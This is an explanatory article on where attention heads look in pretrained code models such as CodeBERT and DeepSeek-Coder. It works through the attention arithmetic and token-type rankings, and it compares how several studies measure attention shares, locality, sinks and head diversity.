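# Where attention heads look in pretrained code models, and how much context the models use

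## What an attention head does and how its behaviour is measured

A pretrained code model is a neural network trained on a large body of source code before anyone adapts it to a particular task, such as completing a half-written line or finding two functions that do the same thing. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The design's central mechanism is attention, which mixes information from other pieces of the text into the model's internal representation of each piece, in proportions computed afresh for each input.

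Several groups have recorded those proportions for code. They report that attention is concentrated on the names programmers choose, on punctuation and on nearby text. A record of attention does not by itself show what a model used, so further evidence is needed to conclude that the models use only a short stretch of code around each point.

Most of the measurements of individual attention heads come from small models released between 2020 and 2023, such as Microsoft's CodeBERT. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger, and outsiders cannot record attention in a model if its maker keeps the internals private.

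### Tokens, layers and heads

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, but it may split a rarer name such as `parseHeader` into fragments called subtokens, here `parse` and `Header`. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, followed by a small network that processes each vector separately. The base version of BERT, the Google text model that many code models build on, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total.

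A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. Stacking these as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani and colleagues write the whole calculation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. For a single pair of tokens, the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

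$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The dot product of a query and a key gives a raw score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps vectors with many dimensions from producing scores so large that nearly all the weight goes to one token and learning slows down. The softmax function then converts token $i$'s scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these values.

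An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic that every head performs. In the line `return a + b;`, the query of the token `b` in a head with $d_k=64$ has dot products of 0, 5.55, 11.09, 0 and 5.55 with the keys of `return`, `a`, `+`, `b` and `;`. Dividing these by $\sqrt{d_k}=8$ gives scores of 0, 0.69, 1.39, 0 and 0.69. Their exponentials are 1, 2, 4, 1 and 2, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The head's output for `b` is therefore the sum of 40% of the value vector of `+`, 20% each of those of `a` and `;`, and 10% each of those of `return` and `b` itself.

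With only one head, `b` would receive information from the rest of the line only through this single average, which blends information from different tokens. Several heads, each with its own matrices, can focus on different tokens at the same time.

### Encoder models and generative models

In the calculation above, `b` attended to the semicolon to its right. This is possible in an encoder model, such as BERT or CodeBERT, because the model processes the whole input at once and each token can attend to tokens on either side. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of those, and trains the model to predict the originals.

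A generative model, such as CodeGen or StarCoder2, writes code token by token, and each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. In the example, `b` can no longer attend to the semicolon, so the remaining exponentials add up to 8 and the weights become 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The weight on the preceding token rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the query and the keys are unchanged. Percentages from the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable, especially near the start of an input, where a token in a generative model has few others to attend to.

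A single attention layer can connect any two tokens that the model allows to interact, however far apart they are. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) presents this as the strength of attention for code, where a function call or a variable definition may be many lines from the place that needs it. Measurement is needed to determine whether trained heads form these long-distance links.

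### Types of token

To describe where attention falls, researchers sort tokens into types.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a name the programmer chose | `total`, `parseHeader` |
| Separator | punctuation that divides code | `;` `,` `{` |
| Keyword | a reserved word of the language | `return`, `if` |
| Operator | a symbol for a calculation, comparison or assignment | `+`, `=` |
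| Data type | a built-in type | `int`, `double` |
| Modifier | a word that controls access to a method or variable | `public`, `private` |
| Literal | a fixed value in the code | `42`, `"yes"` |
| Special token | a marker that the model's input format adds | [CLS], [SEP] |

[CLS] stands at the start of a BERT input, and [SEP] marks the end of each segment. [SEP] is not part of the code, though it is easily confused with a separator in the code.

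Studies sort code tokens into different categories. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT model on Java alone and labelled its tokens with a Java parser, which separated modifiers from keywords. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), a study of CodeBERT, counts the modifiers `public` and `private` as keywords. *Naturalness of Attention* (2023) has a category for literals but none for modifiers. *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) splits identifiers by role, such as method names and input variables, and groups punctuation and constants under "others". Keyword figures from these papers may therefore cover different words.

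Measuring attention between whole words or code tokens also requires a rule for combining subtokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, a study of English text that much of the work on code follows, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) sum the attention to the parts of a split word and average the attention from them, so that each word's outgoing weights still total 1. Sharma and Fard also recombine split tokens, and they found similar results on a sample of code in which nothing had been split. Merging does change which tokens are neighbours. If `parseHeader` is split, attention from `Header` to `parse` is attention to the previous token, but after merging it becomes attention from the name to itself. Some heads in text models attend between parts of a word in this way. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes how a head can link "iens" to "sap" to rebuild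 "sapiens".

### Attention share, attention per token and locality

The weights below complete the example for an encoder head. Each row shows the attention one token gives, and the bottom row shows the total attention each token receives.

| From ↓ to → | `return` | `a` | `+` | `b` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| `a` | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| `+` | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
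| `b` | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| `;` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Received | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The attention share of a type is the fraction of all attention that its tokens receive. The two identifiers receive 1.8 of the 5.0 available, a share of 36%. The separator has 28%, the operator 20% and the keyword 16%. Attention per token divides the share by the number of tokens of that type. Each identifier then has 18%, which is less than the separator or the operator, and slightly less than the 20% that every token would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

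The same table can therefore support both the claim that identifiers get the most attention and the claim that they get less than their frequency would predict. The difference matters for real code, which contains many identifiers and separators. *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* adds up attention by category, which gives each category's share. Sharma and Fard divide the attention on [CLS] and [SEP] by the number of times each occurs, and note that high values for identifiers and separators may reflect how often those types appear.

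Locality is the degree to which a head's attention falls on tokens close to the one being processed. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, a paper on making long inputs cheaper to process, turn an analysis by Clark and colleagues into a single score. First add up the head's weights at each distance $d$, then divide by the total, then add up the part that lies inside a window of $W$ positions:

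$$M(d)=\sum_{|i-j|=d}\alpha_{ij},\qquad p(d)=\frac{M(d)}{\sum_{u}M(u)},\qquad s=\sum_{d=0}^{W-1}p(d)$$

Ghaddar and colleagues define this score for generative models, where distance runs only backwards. An encoder also attends forwards, so we use the absolute distance here. In the example, the weights at distances 0 to 4 add up to 0.9, 2.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing by 5 gives 0.18, 0.46, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.08. With $W=2$, which covers the token itself and its immediate neighbours, the score is 0.18 + 0.46 = 0.64.

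A score of 0.64 is not especially high for a line of five tokens, where a head that spread its weight evenly would score 0.52. On an input of 128 tokens, an even spread would score about 0.02, and 0.64 would be remarkable. The score depends just as much on the window. Ghaddar and colleagues use $W=1024$, and with that window every head of a model reading 128 tokens scores exactly 1. A head that attends only to the token itself also scores 1, because distance 0 counts. A locality score is therefore hard to interpret without its window, the length of the input and the score for an even spread. Even with those, Ghaddar and colleagues found the score a poor guide to which heads they could confine to a window without harming the model.

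### Previous-token heads and attention sinks

Some local heads, called previous-token heads, put most of their attention on the token just before the current one. They pass on information about that token, which later layers can use to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the input. In English BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that on average put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five that did the same for the next token.

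An attention sink is a token that receives much attention while contributing little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, stresses that both conditions matter. The semicolon in the example receives more attention than any other token, but the weights don't show how much information it contributes, so they can't establish whether it is a sink. Sinks are usually explained by the rule that weights sum to 1, which means a head must put its weight somewhere even when it finds nothing relevant. Clark and colleagues describe a BERT head in which the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10 of that model, [SEP] receives more than half of all attention, compared with the 1/64 it would receive if attention were spread evenly.

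In generative models the sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the one-way design, in which every later token can attend to the first token, but the first can attend only to itself and so receives no information from other tokens through attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports first-token sinks in many heads, and they persisted in several of those heads after the developers added a purpose-built sink. Sinks may play a larger role than "contributing little" suggests, since *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they help suppress noise from weakly attending heads.

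Sinks also distort the measurements. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token of a long file gets a low locality score and looks like a long-range head, though it may retrieve almost no information from that token. A fixed threshold for detecting sinks can also fail on short inputs. One criterion in the survey by Su and colleagues requires a token to receive, for example, 1,000 times the average attention. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so tokens receive a total of 1 on average, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the input. In a 128-token input, the maximum is therefore 128 times the average, too low to meet the criterion.

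Averaging attention over heads can hide what individual heads do. Suppose one head in a layer of 12 puts 95% of its weight on the previous token and the other eleven put 5% there. The layer average is 12.5%, which describes none of them. If six heads put 90% on the first token and six put nothing there, the average is 45%, although no head's weight is close to that. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image model, using entropy, which is zero when all attention falls on one position and highest when it is spread evenly. The paper's specially trained model had more concentrated heads than the original, yet its entropy was high when it was calculated after averaging the heads.

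Giving each head a single label can also hide some of its functions. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that labelling heads by their strongest pattern can classify 70% or more of them as "first-token" heads in text models with at least 410 million parameters. Some of those heads also have other functions, so Xu screens every head for each pattern separately.

### Where attention falls, what moves, and what the output depends on

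Attention weights measure where a head attends, but not what information it moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two are separable. Queries and keys determine the weights, while the value and output matrices determine what the head reads from one token and writes to another. Two heads with identical attention weights can therefore move different information. If the value vector of `+` is close to zero, a weight of 40% on `+` adds almost nothing to the head's output, so some studies also take the length of the vectors into account.

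The distance over which a head attends can also understate how far away its information comes from. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information about other tokens as well as its own, because earlier heads have added it. A head in layer 6 with all its weight on the neighbouring token may therefore be receiving information from fifty lines away.

Finding out what the output depends on requires causal evidence. Clark and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would alter BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, changing that attention would make very little difference. Xu switched heads off in a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. Removing four selected heads cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20. Removing four random heads from the same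 layer left accuracy unchanged, so the drop depended on which heads were removed.

A model's used context is the part of the input that affects the output when removed or changed. It can be much smaller than the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take in. To measure used context, researchers have to edit the code the model reads and compare the model's outputs.

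## Which types of code token receive the most attention

Researchers disagree about which type of code token receives the most attention. In a BERT model trained on Java, identifiers and separators receive the most and data types the least. In CodeBERT, where attention was measured differently, keywords, access modifiers and the data type `boolean` receive the most. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers report each type's share of attention and others report attention per token, but some of it remains after accounting for this difference.

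### A BERT model trained only on Java

To compare attention on code with Clark and colleagues' results for English, Sharma and Fard needed a model that differed from English BERT only in its training text. They found no public model of this kind trained purely on code, so they trained BERT-base from scratch on 164,923 Java records, with all comments removed, from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions from GitHub. The model has 144 heads, like the English original, and learned the same two tasks, predicting hidden tokens and judging whether one stretch of text follows another. On validation data it predicted 87.44% of the hidden tokens correctly and got 94.75% of the judgements right.

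Sharma and Fard ran the model on Java functions held out from training and plotted, for every head, the attention that each type of token received. Identifiers received the most up to layer 11, between 30% and 45%. Separators came second and overtook identifiers in layer 12. Operators, keywords, modifiers and data types received much less, in descending order. Sharma and Fard call these low values surprising, because a Java program compiles only if its data types are right. Up to layer 11, most of the attention from identifiers also went to identifiers, mainly themselves and their close neighbours.

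The special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] received little attention, averaging between 0 and 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in English BERT. The two ranges may not be directly comparable, because Sharma and Fard divide by the number of times each special token occurs, whereas Clark and colleagues add the attention to both [SEP] tokens in an input. If the Java inputs also contained two [SEP] tokens, adding them would raise the upper end for [SEP] to 0.20, which is still far below 0.6.

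They cannot have divided the identifier figures in the same way, because four identifiers at 30% each would receive more than all of the attention in a function. The 30–45% must therefore be the share that all identifiers receive together. The published code, *Code Attention BERT*, fits this reading, since it adapts the scripts of Clark and colleagues, who also report shares. Identifiers and separators may therefore receive the most attention because they occur often, as Sharma and Fard acknowledge.

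A second experiment gives some reason to doubt that a token type's share of attention reflects what a model has learned about that type. Sharma and Fard hid all the tokens of one type in a function and checked whether the model filled the gaps with tokens of that type, even if they weren't the original tokens. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

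| Hidden type | F1 for predicting the type |
|---|---|
| Modifier | 0.99 |
| Separator | 0.98 |
| Operator | 0.96 |
| Identifier | 0.93 |
| Keyword | 0.79 |
| Data type | 0.78 |
| Decimal integer | 0.61 |

Sharma and Fard link the low scores for integers, data types and keywords to how little attention these tokens receive. But modifiers and operators also receive little attention, and the model predicts both more reliably than identifiers. Sharma and Fard point out that modifiers are easy to guess because Java has only a handful of them.

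### Identifier vectors in place of [CLS]

Programmers who use BERT to classify text usually pass on only the [CLS] vector, which is meant to summarise the whole input. Sharma and Fard reasoned that if the model attends to identifiers and neglects [CLS], the identifiers' vectors might summarise code better. They tested this on clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, using 901,028 training examples and 415,416 test examples from BigCloneBench.

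They kept the Java model's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. One version of the classifier received the [CLS] vector from a given layer, and the other received a sum of all identifier vectors, each weighted by its attention value. They repeated the comparison for each of the 12 layers and for the pooled output, which is the result of a final transformation that BERT applies after the last layer.

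The identifiers did better everywhere. Sharma and Fard publish the identifier scores and the percentage gains, and dividing one by the other recovers the [CLS] scores:

| Layer | F1 with [CLS] | F1 with identifiers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 605% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 185% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 35% |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 10% |
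| Pooled output | 0.84 | 0.88 | 4% |

The 605% gain featured in the paper's abstract is so large because the baseline is low. The identifier score hardly changes from layer to layer, while the [CLS] score is only 0.12 at layer 1. The implied precision and recall of that layer-1 [CLS] classifier are 0.068 and 0.50. If the scores are averages over the two classes, a classifier that labels every pair a clone would get these values when about 14% of pairs are clones, and its F1 would be 0.12, as observed. On the same assumptions, always answering "not a clone" would have given an F1 of 0.46. The layer-1 baseline had therefore probably learned nothing useful, and the fairest single figure for the benefit of identifiers is the 4% gain at the pooled output, where [CLS] does best.

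[CLS] does badly in early layers because it is the same token in every input, so its vector can only gain information about a particular function through attention. After one layer, attention has updated that vector only once, whereas an identifier's vector holds information about the name from the start.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether attention was the right guide to choosing identifiers. Low attention to [CLS] means that other tokens take little information from it, but how well [CLS] summarises the input depends on its own attention to other tokens. That attention can be broad even when [CLS] receives almost none. Clark and colleagues found that [CLS] attends very broadly in the last layer of English BERT. The identifier version also adds up many vectors, while the [CLS] version uses one. Sharma and Fard did not test a sum of separator vectors, or of all the vectors in the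 function, so their gain could come from the names or simply from using more of the input.

They repeated the comparison on CodeBERT, using only the pooled output. F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.76 in CodeBERT and from 0.63 to 0.79 in a variant trained only to predict hidden tokens. These gains of 21% and 25% are better evidence that identifier vectors are useful for this task than the 605% gain, because they start from a reasonable baseline.

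### Keywords and modifiers in CodeBERT

*Diet Code Is Healthy* reports a very different ranking. The researchers wanted to find tokens they could cut from the input so that CodeBERT would need less computation. They passed functions from CodeSearchNet through CodeBERT, averaged the attention each token received over all layers and heads, and then averaged again over every occurrence of the same token in the collection. This gave one number for each distinct token, such as `public`, `return` or `File`. They left out tokens that appeared fewer than 50 times.

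Among Java tokens, `boolean` received the highest average attention, 0.0294, and `coverage` the lowest, 0.00005. Among keywords, which here include modifiers but apparently not `boolean`, `private` ranked first with 0.0115. The modifiers `public` and `static` were also near the top, followed by `finally` and `return`. Branching keywords such as `if` and `switch` received less, and `interface` received the least, 0.0007. Common data structure names such as `Map`, `List` and `String` also scored high. In Python, `def` and `return` scored well above `if` and `for`.

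The researchers also sorted statements into 21 kinds. Method signatures, the opening lines that give a method's name and parameters, received the most attention (0.0041), and `case` statements received the least (0.0023). Return statements, arithmetic and calls to other functions ranked high, and loops ranked low. The researchers conclude that CodeBERT gives attention to code that shows a method's overall purpose and gives little to its control flow.

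The result for signatures depends partly on the result for modifiers. A statement's score is a weighted average of its tokens' scores, with weights computed by a softmax over the same scores. The weights are meant to reduce the influence of unimportant tokens, but the scores all lie between 0 and 0.03, so their exponentials differ by at most 3% and the published formula gives almost a plain average. A signature that begins with `public static` will therefore score high largely because `public` and `static` do.

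Function length could also produce part of the ranking. The average weight per token is 1/20, or 0.05, in a function of 20 tokens and 0.005 in one of 200. Suppose CodeBERT spread its attention evenly within two functions of these lengths, both beginning with `public` and only the longer one containing `switch`. The average would be 0.0275 for `public` and 0.005 for `switch`, a ratio of 5.5 to 1 due entirely to length. Modifiers and `return` appear in many very short methods, as does `boolean`, in one-line tests such as `isEmpty`, but a `switch` statement needs a longer method. *Diet Code Is Healthy* mentions no correction for length, and its scores of a few thousandths are about what one would expect without one.

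Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LEANCODE*, object to the averaging for another reason. They write the average for a token $t$ as

$$\mu_t=\frac{\sum s_t}{n_t}$$

where the sum runs over the attention $s_t$ that the token receives at each of its $n_t$ occurrences. They found that the same token can score high in one place and low in another. Names score high in method signatures, in function calls and in return statements, and low in conditions and expressions. Wang and colleagues therefore average separately within each kind of statement:

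$$\mu_t^{c}=\frac{\sum_{t\in c} s_t}{n_t^{c}}$$

where $c$ is the kind of statement and $n_t^c$ the number of times the token appears in it.

They applied this to CodeBERT after training it for code search, the task of matching code to a description, and counted only the attention from [CLS] in the last layer. Tokens averaged 1.75 on the study's scale in method signatures, 0.20 in return statements and 0.04 in `case` statements. With a single average per token, the scores for the same 21 kinds of statement had ranged only from 0.22 to 0.34. A token's place in the function seems to matter at least as much as its type. But signatures also come first in CodeSearchNet functions, so the comparison can't separate attention to signatures from attention to whatever comes first.

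### How shares and averages can rank types differently

The figures from Sharma and Fard and from *Diet Code Is Healthy* can both be right. In a function of 100 tokens, for example, 40 identifiers might receive 40% of the attention and 5 keywords 10%. The identifiers would receive more attention in total, but each keyword would receive twice as much, on average, as each identifier.

| Type | Number of tokens | Attention share | Attention per token | Compared with an even spread |
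|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 40 | 40% | 1% | 1.0 times |
| Keywords | 5 | 10% | 2% | 2.0 times |
| All others | 55 | 50% | 0.9% | 0.9 times |

Identifiers receive four times as much attention as keywords in total, but the average keyword receives twice as much as the average identifier. The last column divides a type's share of attention by its share of the tokens. This ratio best shows whether a model favours a type, because a value of 1 means that the type receives attention in proportion to its frequency.

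Sharma and Fard don't report how many identifiers their data contains, but another study makes an estimate possible. *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022) uses a Java dataset with exactly the same numbers of training, validation and test records, and gives token counts for the test set. Method and variable names make up 26% of those tokens. Type names make up another 8%, and a Java parser would label some of them, such as `String`, as identifiers. If identifiers are 26–34% of the tokens, their 30–45% share of attention is between 0.9 and 1.8 times what an even spread would give them. The estimate is rough, since the two studies may split code into tokens differently. It suggests that the Java model favours identifiers mildly if at all, and that they receive a large share of attention mostly because there are many of them.

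Data types can likewise come last in one study while `boolean` comes first in the other, because a rare type of token can receive a tiny share of the total attention but a lot per token.

### Attention while a model writes its output

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models*, measured a different kind of attention, which a decoder gives to the tokens of the input function as it writes each output token. The decoder is a second stack of layers, which they added to CodeBERT and to GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns from data flow. They trained each combination on three tasks: describing a function in English, translating Java into C#, and correcting faulty Java.

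They added up this attention in seven categories, divided each total by the number of tokens in the category, and rescaled the seven results to sum to 100. For CodeBERT describing Java functions, the name of the method scored 39.4%. This does not mean that the name received 39% of the attention. Multiplying each score by the published token count and rescaling recovers the shares:

| Category | Share of tokens | Published score | Attention share |
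|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 1.7% | 39.4% | 7.1% |
| Input variables | 5.6% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| Names of called methods | 5.4% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Local variables | 12.9% | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Type names | 8.1% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Keywords, including modifiers | 9.4% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Others, mostly punctuation and constants | 56.9% | 7.5% | 46.7% |

The method name receives about four times as much attention as an even spread would give it, which makes sense for a model that has to describe what the method does. Yet it accounts for only 7% of the total. Almost half goes to "others", the category with the second-lowest score per token. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues defend their categories by saying that few contributing tokens are left in "others", which fits the category's low score per token but not its large share of the attention. The four groups of names together make up 26% of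 the tokens and receive 36% of the attention, or 1.4 times an even spread.

The ranking changes with the task. In translation from Java to C#, the method name's score falls to 21.4%, while type names rise to 20.7% and the names of called methods score highest, at 24.3%. In code correction, the method name, called methods, local variables and input variables all score between 16% and 22%. A translation has to reproduce every type and call, whereas a one-line description can omit most of them. Differences between tasks are easier to interpret than the ranking within one task, because the categories and counting method stay the same.

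Models that distribute attention similarly can still perform very differently. GraphCodeBERT's attention figures are close to CodeBERT's in most cases, with 41.0% for the method name when it describes Java functions, but its descriptions were far worse. On BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's text and a human's, it scored 5.3 for Java, against 17.65 for CodeBERT.

### Differences between programming languages

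In *CAT-probing*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They ran 3,000 functions in each language through CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder (a model trained both to read and to write code) and RoBERTa, a text model that the other three build on. They divided tokens into much finer types than the other studies did, counting `public`, `return` and the closing bracket as separate types. They ranked these types by attention as the first step towards a score for how closely attention follows the syntax tree.

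Chen and colleagues average the heads of a layer, set a threshold that a quarter of all the attention weights exceed, and calculate the proportion of each token type's weights that lie above it. They then rank the types for each model and add up the ranks. The leading types were `public`, string literals and `return` in Java, and `for`, `if` and the closing bracket in Python. They remark that a human programmer would not consider these tokens the most important. They also remark that the Python pattern differs most from the others, which they attribute to Python's smaller number of token types.

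The Java result agrees well with *Diet Code Is Healthy*, where `public` and `return` also rank high. The Python result does not, since `if` and `for` are among the keywords that rank low there. The difference in measures could explain this disagreement. Chen and colleagues use the proportion of weights above a threshold, which is high for tokens that often receive moderate attention, whereas a few very large weights can raise an average. For example, with a threshold of 0.01, suppose half the weights of one token type are 0.02, a tenth of the weights of another are 0.5, and all the rest are 0. The first type ranks higher by proportion (50% against 10%), but the second ranks higher by average weight (0.05 against 0.01).

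Chen and colleagues average the attention to the parts of a split name, while Clark and colleagues add it up. If `parse` and `Header` receive 2% each, the whole name counts as 2% by the first rule and 4% by the second, so averaging gives long identifiers lower scores than adding would. Chen and colleagues also don't make clear whether they assign a weight to the type of the token that gives the attention or the type of the token that receives it. If they use the giving token, their ranking shows which types of token attend strongly to something, whereas the other studies measure which types receive attention.

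Chen and colleagues add that attention gradually focuses on "some special tokens" in the later layers, but they don't name the tokens. If they mean [CLS] and [SEP], their finding conflicts with the low values for those tokens in Sharma and Fard's Java model.

### Operators and delimiters in a generative model

Newer work on generative models suggests that structural tokens, rather than names, receive the most attention. In *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the points where a mistake would do the most damage to the code that follows, so that a system could look up more information there. One of their signals is the attention a token receives from later tokens. They flag the token if the five largest of these attention weights average more than 0.05.

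DeepSeek-Coder is an openly available generative model. Among the tokens that received high attention in its 1.3-billion-parameter version, and that the model predicted correctly and with confidence, operators were 1.86 times as common as in the code overall. Delimiters also made up a large part of this group.

Tokens that the model predicted incorrectly or with low confidence rarely received high attention. Among tokens predicted both incorrectly and with low confidence, keywords were 7.64 times as common as usual. Duan and colleagues conclude that models focus on tokens they predict with confidence. Their measure favours strong attention from a few tokens, since a token qualifies if five later tokens attend to it strongly, even if the rest give it almost no attention.

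### Where the studies still disagree

The measures differ in more than the division by frequency:

| Study | Attention counted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Fard | among the tokens of the input, for each head | share of each type |
| *Diet Code Is Healthy* | among the tokens of the input, averaged over all layers and heads | average for each distinct token |
| Wang and colleagues | from [CLS], in the last layer | average for each token within a kind of statement |
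| Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues | from each output token to the input, averaged over six layers | attention per token, rescaled to total 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | among the tokens of the input, averaged over a layer's heads | proportion of weights above a threshold |
| Duan and colleagues | from later tokens to earlier ones | frequency among highly attended tokens, compared with normal |

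Two studies of CodeBERT on Java disagree about keywords. *Diet Code Is Healthy* ranks them near the top, while Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues give them the lowest score of all seven categories. Both studies divided attention by the number of tokens and counted modifiers as keywords, so the difference between shares and averages can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is the missing correction for function length, which would inflate the scores of `public` and `private`. Another is that keywords may be more useful for filling in hidden code than for writing an English description. Applying both studies' measures to the same functions, before and after training the model to write descriptions, would separate the two explanations.

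## How attention varies with distance and layer

A token's position also affects how much attention it receives. In the BERT model trained on Java, about 30% of attention goes to immediate neighbours, and this share barely changes from layer to layer. Other researchers found strong links between distant tokens in the deeper layers of CodeBERT. Both findings can be true of the same layer because the first is an average and the second uses the largest weight from any head.

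### Attention to neighbouring tokens

Sharma and Fard measured how much attention a token gives to itself, to the token on its left and to the token on its right. They report an average of 30% on the left and right token, but their wording leaves it unclear whether the two neighbours receive 30% together or 30% each. The two readings leave very different amounts for the rest of the function:

| | 30% for both together | 30% for each |
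|---|---|---|
| Attention to the two neighbours | 30% | 60% |
| Compared with an even spread | 38 times | 77 times |
| Attention to the token itself | up to about 15% | up to about 30% |
| Attention to all other tokens | 55–70% | 10–40% |

The comparison with an even spread assumes a 256-token input, where a token's two neighbours, out of 255 other tokens, would receive 0.8% of the attention. The last two rows rely on Sharma and Fard's finding that a token attends less to itself than to either neighbour, except in layer 11, where the amounts are about the same.

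Attention is strongly local on either reading of the 30% figure. But if the figure covers both neighbours, more than half of all attention goes to tokens at least two places away, so it doesn't show that the model attends mostly to adjacent tokens.

A token's attention to itself is low in the first layers and rises in layers 5 to 9. This seems to conflict with Sharma and Fard's conclusion that identifiers attend to themselves more than to anything else, but the two could both hold if separators and other tokens attend very little to themselves. Sharma and Fard don't break down attention to the token itself by token type, though, and they illustrate the claim about identifiers with two names in one function, at layer 10.

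Local attention may also explain part of the ranking of token types. A head that always attends to the previous token gives each type a share of attention almost exactly equal to its frequency. If a third or more of the Java model's attention goes to neighbouring tokens because of position alone, identifiers and separators will receive a large share simply because most tokens are next to an identifier or separator.

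In English BERT, Clark and colleagues also found that most heads give little attention to the current token. Nine heads put more than half their attention on the previous or next token, and six of these are in early layers (1 to 4). The Java model could have a similar arrangement, since a few strongly local heads might not show up in its flat average.

### How much the heads differ

Sharma and Fard also compared all 144 heads with one another, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. For weights $P$ and $Q$ that two heads give from the same token,

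$$JS(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j\log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M_j=\frac{P_j+Q_j}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the heads distribute their attention identically and 1 if they never attend to the same token. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the next, and another does the reverse. The average $M$ is 0.5 for both tokens, and the divergence is 0.53. Clark and colleagues sum the divergence over all tokens to get a single distance between two heads.

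Heads in the Java model are most diverse in the middle layers and more similar in the lower and upper layers. They are slightly more alike than the heads in English BERT, which Sharma and Fard tentatively attribute to the repetitiveness of code. Special tokens may be another reason. Clark and colleagues found that in English BERT, early heads often attend to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and deep heads to full stops and commas. These differences make heads in different layers less alike. The Java model's heads attend little to special tokens, so they vary less in this way.

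The diversity of heads in a layer doesn't measure how far they attend. A previous-token head and a next-token head both attend to adjacent tokens, yet their divergence is 1, the maximum. The divergence between a previous-token head and a head that attends 200 tokens back is also 1. The greater diversity in the middle layers could therefore come from many kinds of local head or from a mixture of local and long-range heads.

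Sharma and Fard suggest that a smaller model might do as well because the heads are similar. Clark and colleagues also found that heads within a layer are often alike, and were a little surprised, because earlier work had improved translation by pushing heads to behave differently. They suggest that the redundancy may come from attention dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some attention weights to zero. But heads with similar attention weights can still pass on different information, so comparing the weights alone can't show which heads could be removed.

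### Distant links in CodeBERT

Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, looked for signs of program structure in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. For each pair of tokens in a layer, they kept only the largest weight that any of the 12 heads gives:

$$A_l(i,j)=\max_{h}\,\alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

where $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. They plotted these values as a grid for an example function. In the lower layers the high values lie along the diagonal, which means that tokens attend to their neighbours. In deeper layers the pattern breaks up into scattered points, many of them linking distant tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower layers carry most information about word order and higher layers carry more about meaning and the task. They show this pattern for one CodeBERT input and report seeing similar ones in GraphCodeBERT.

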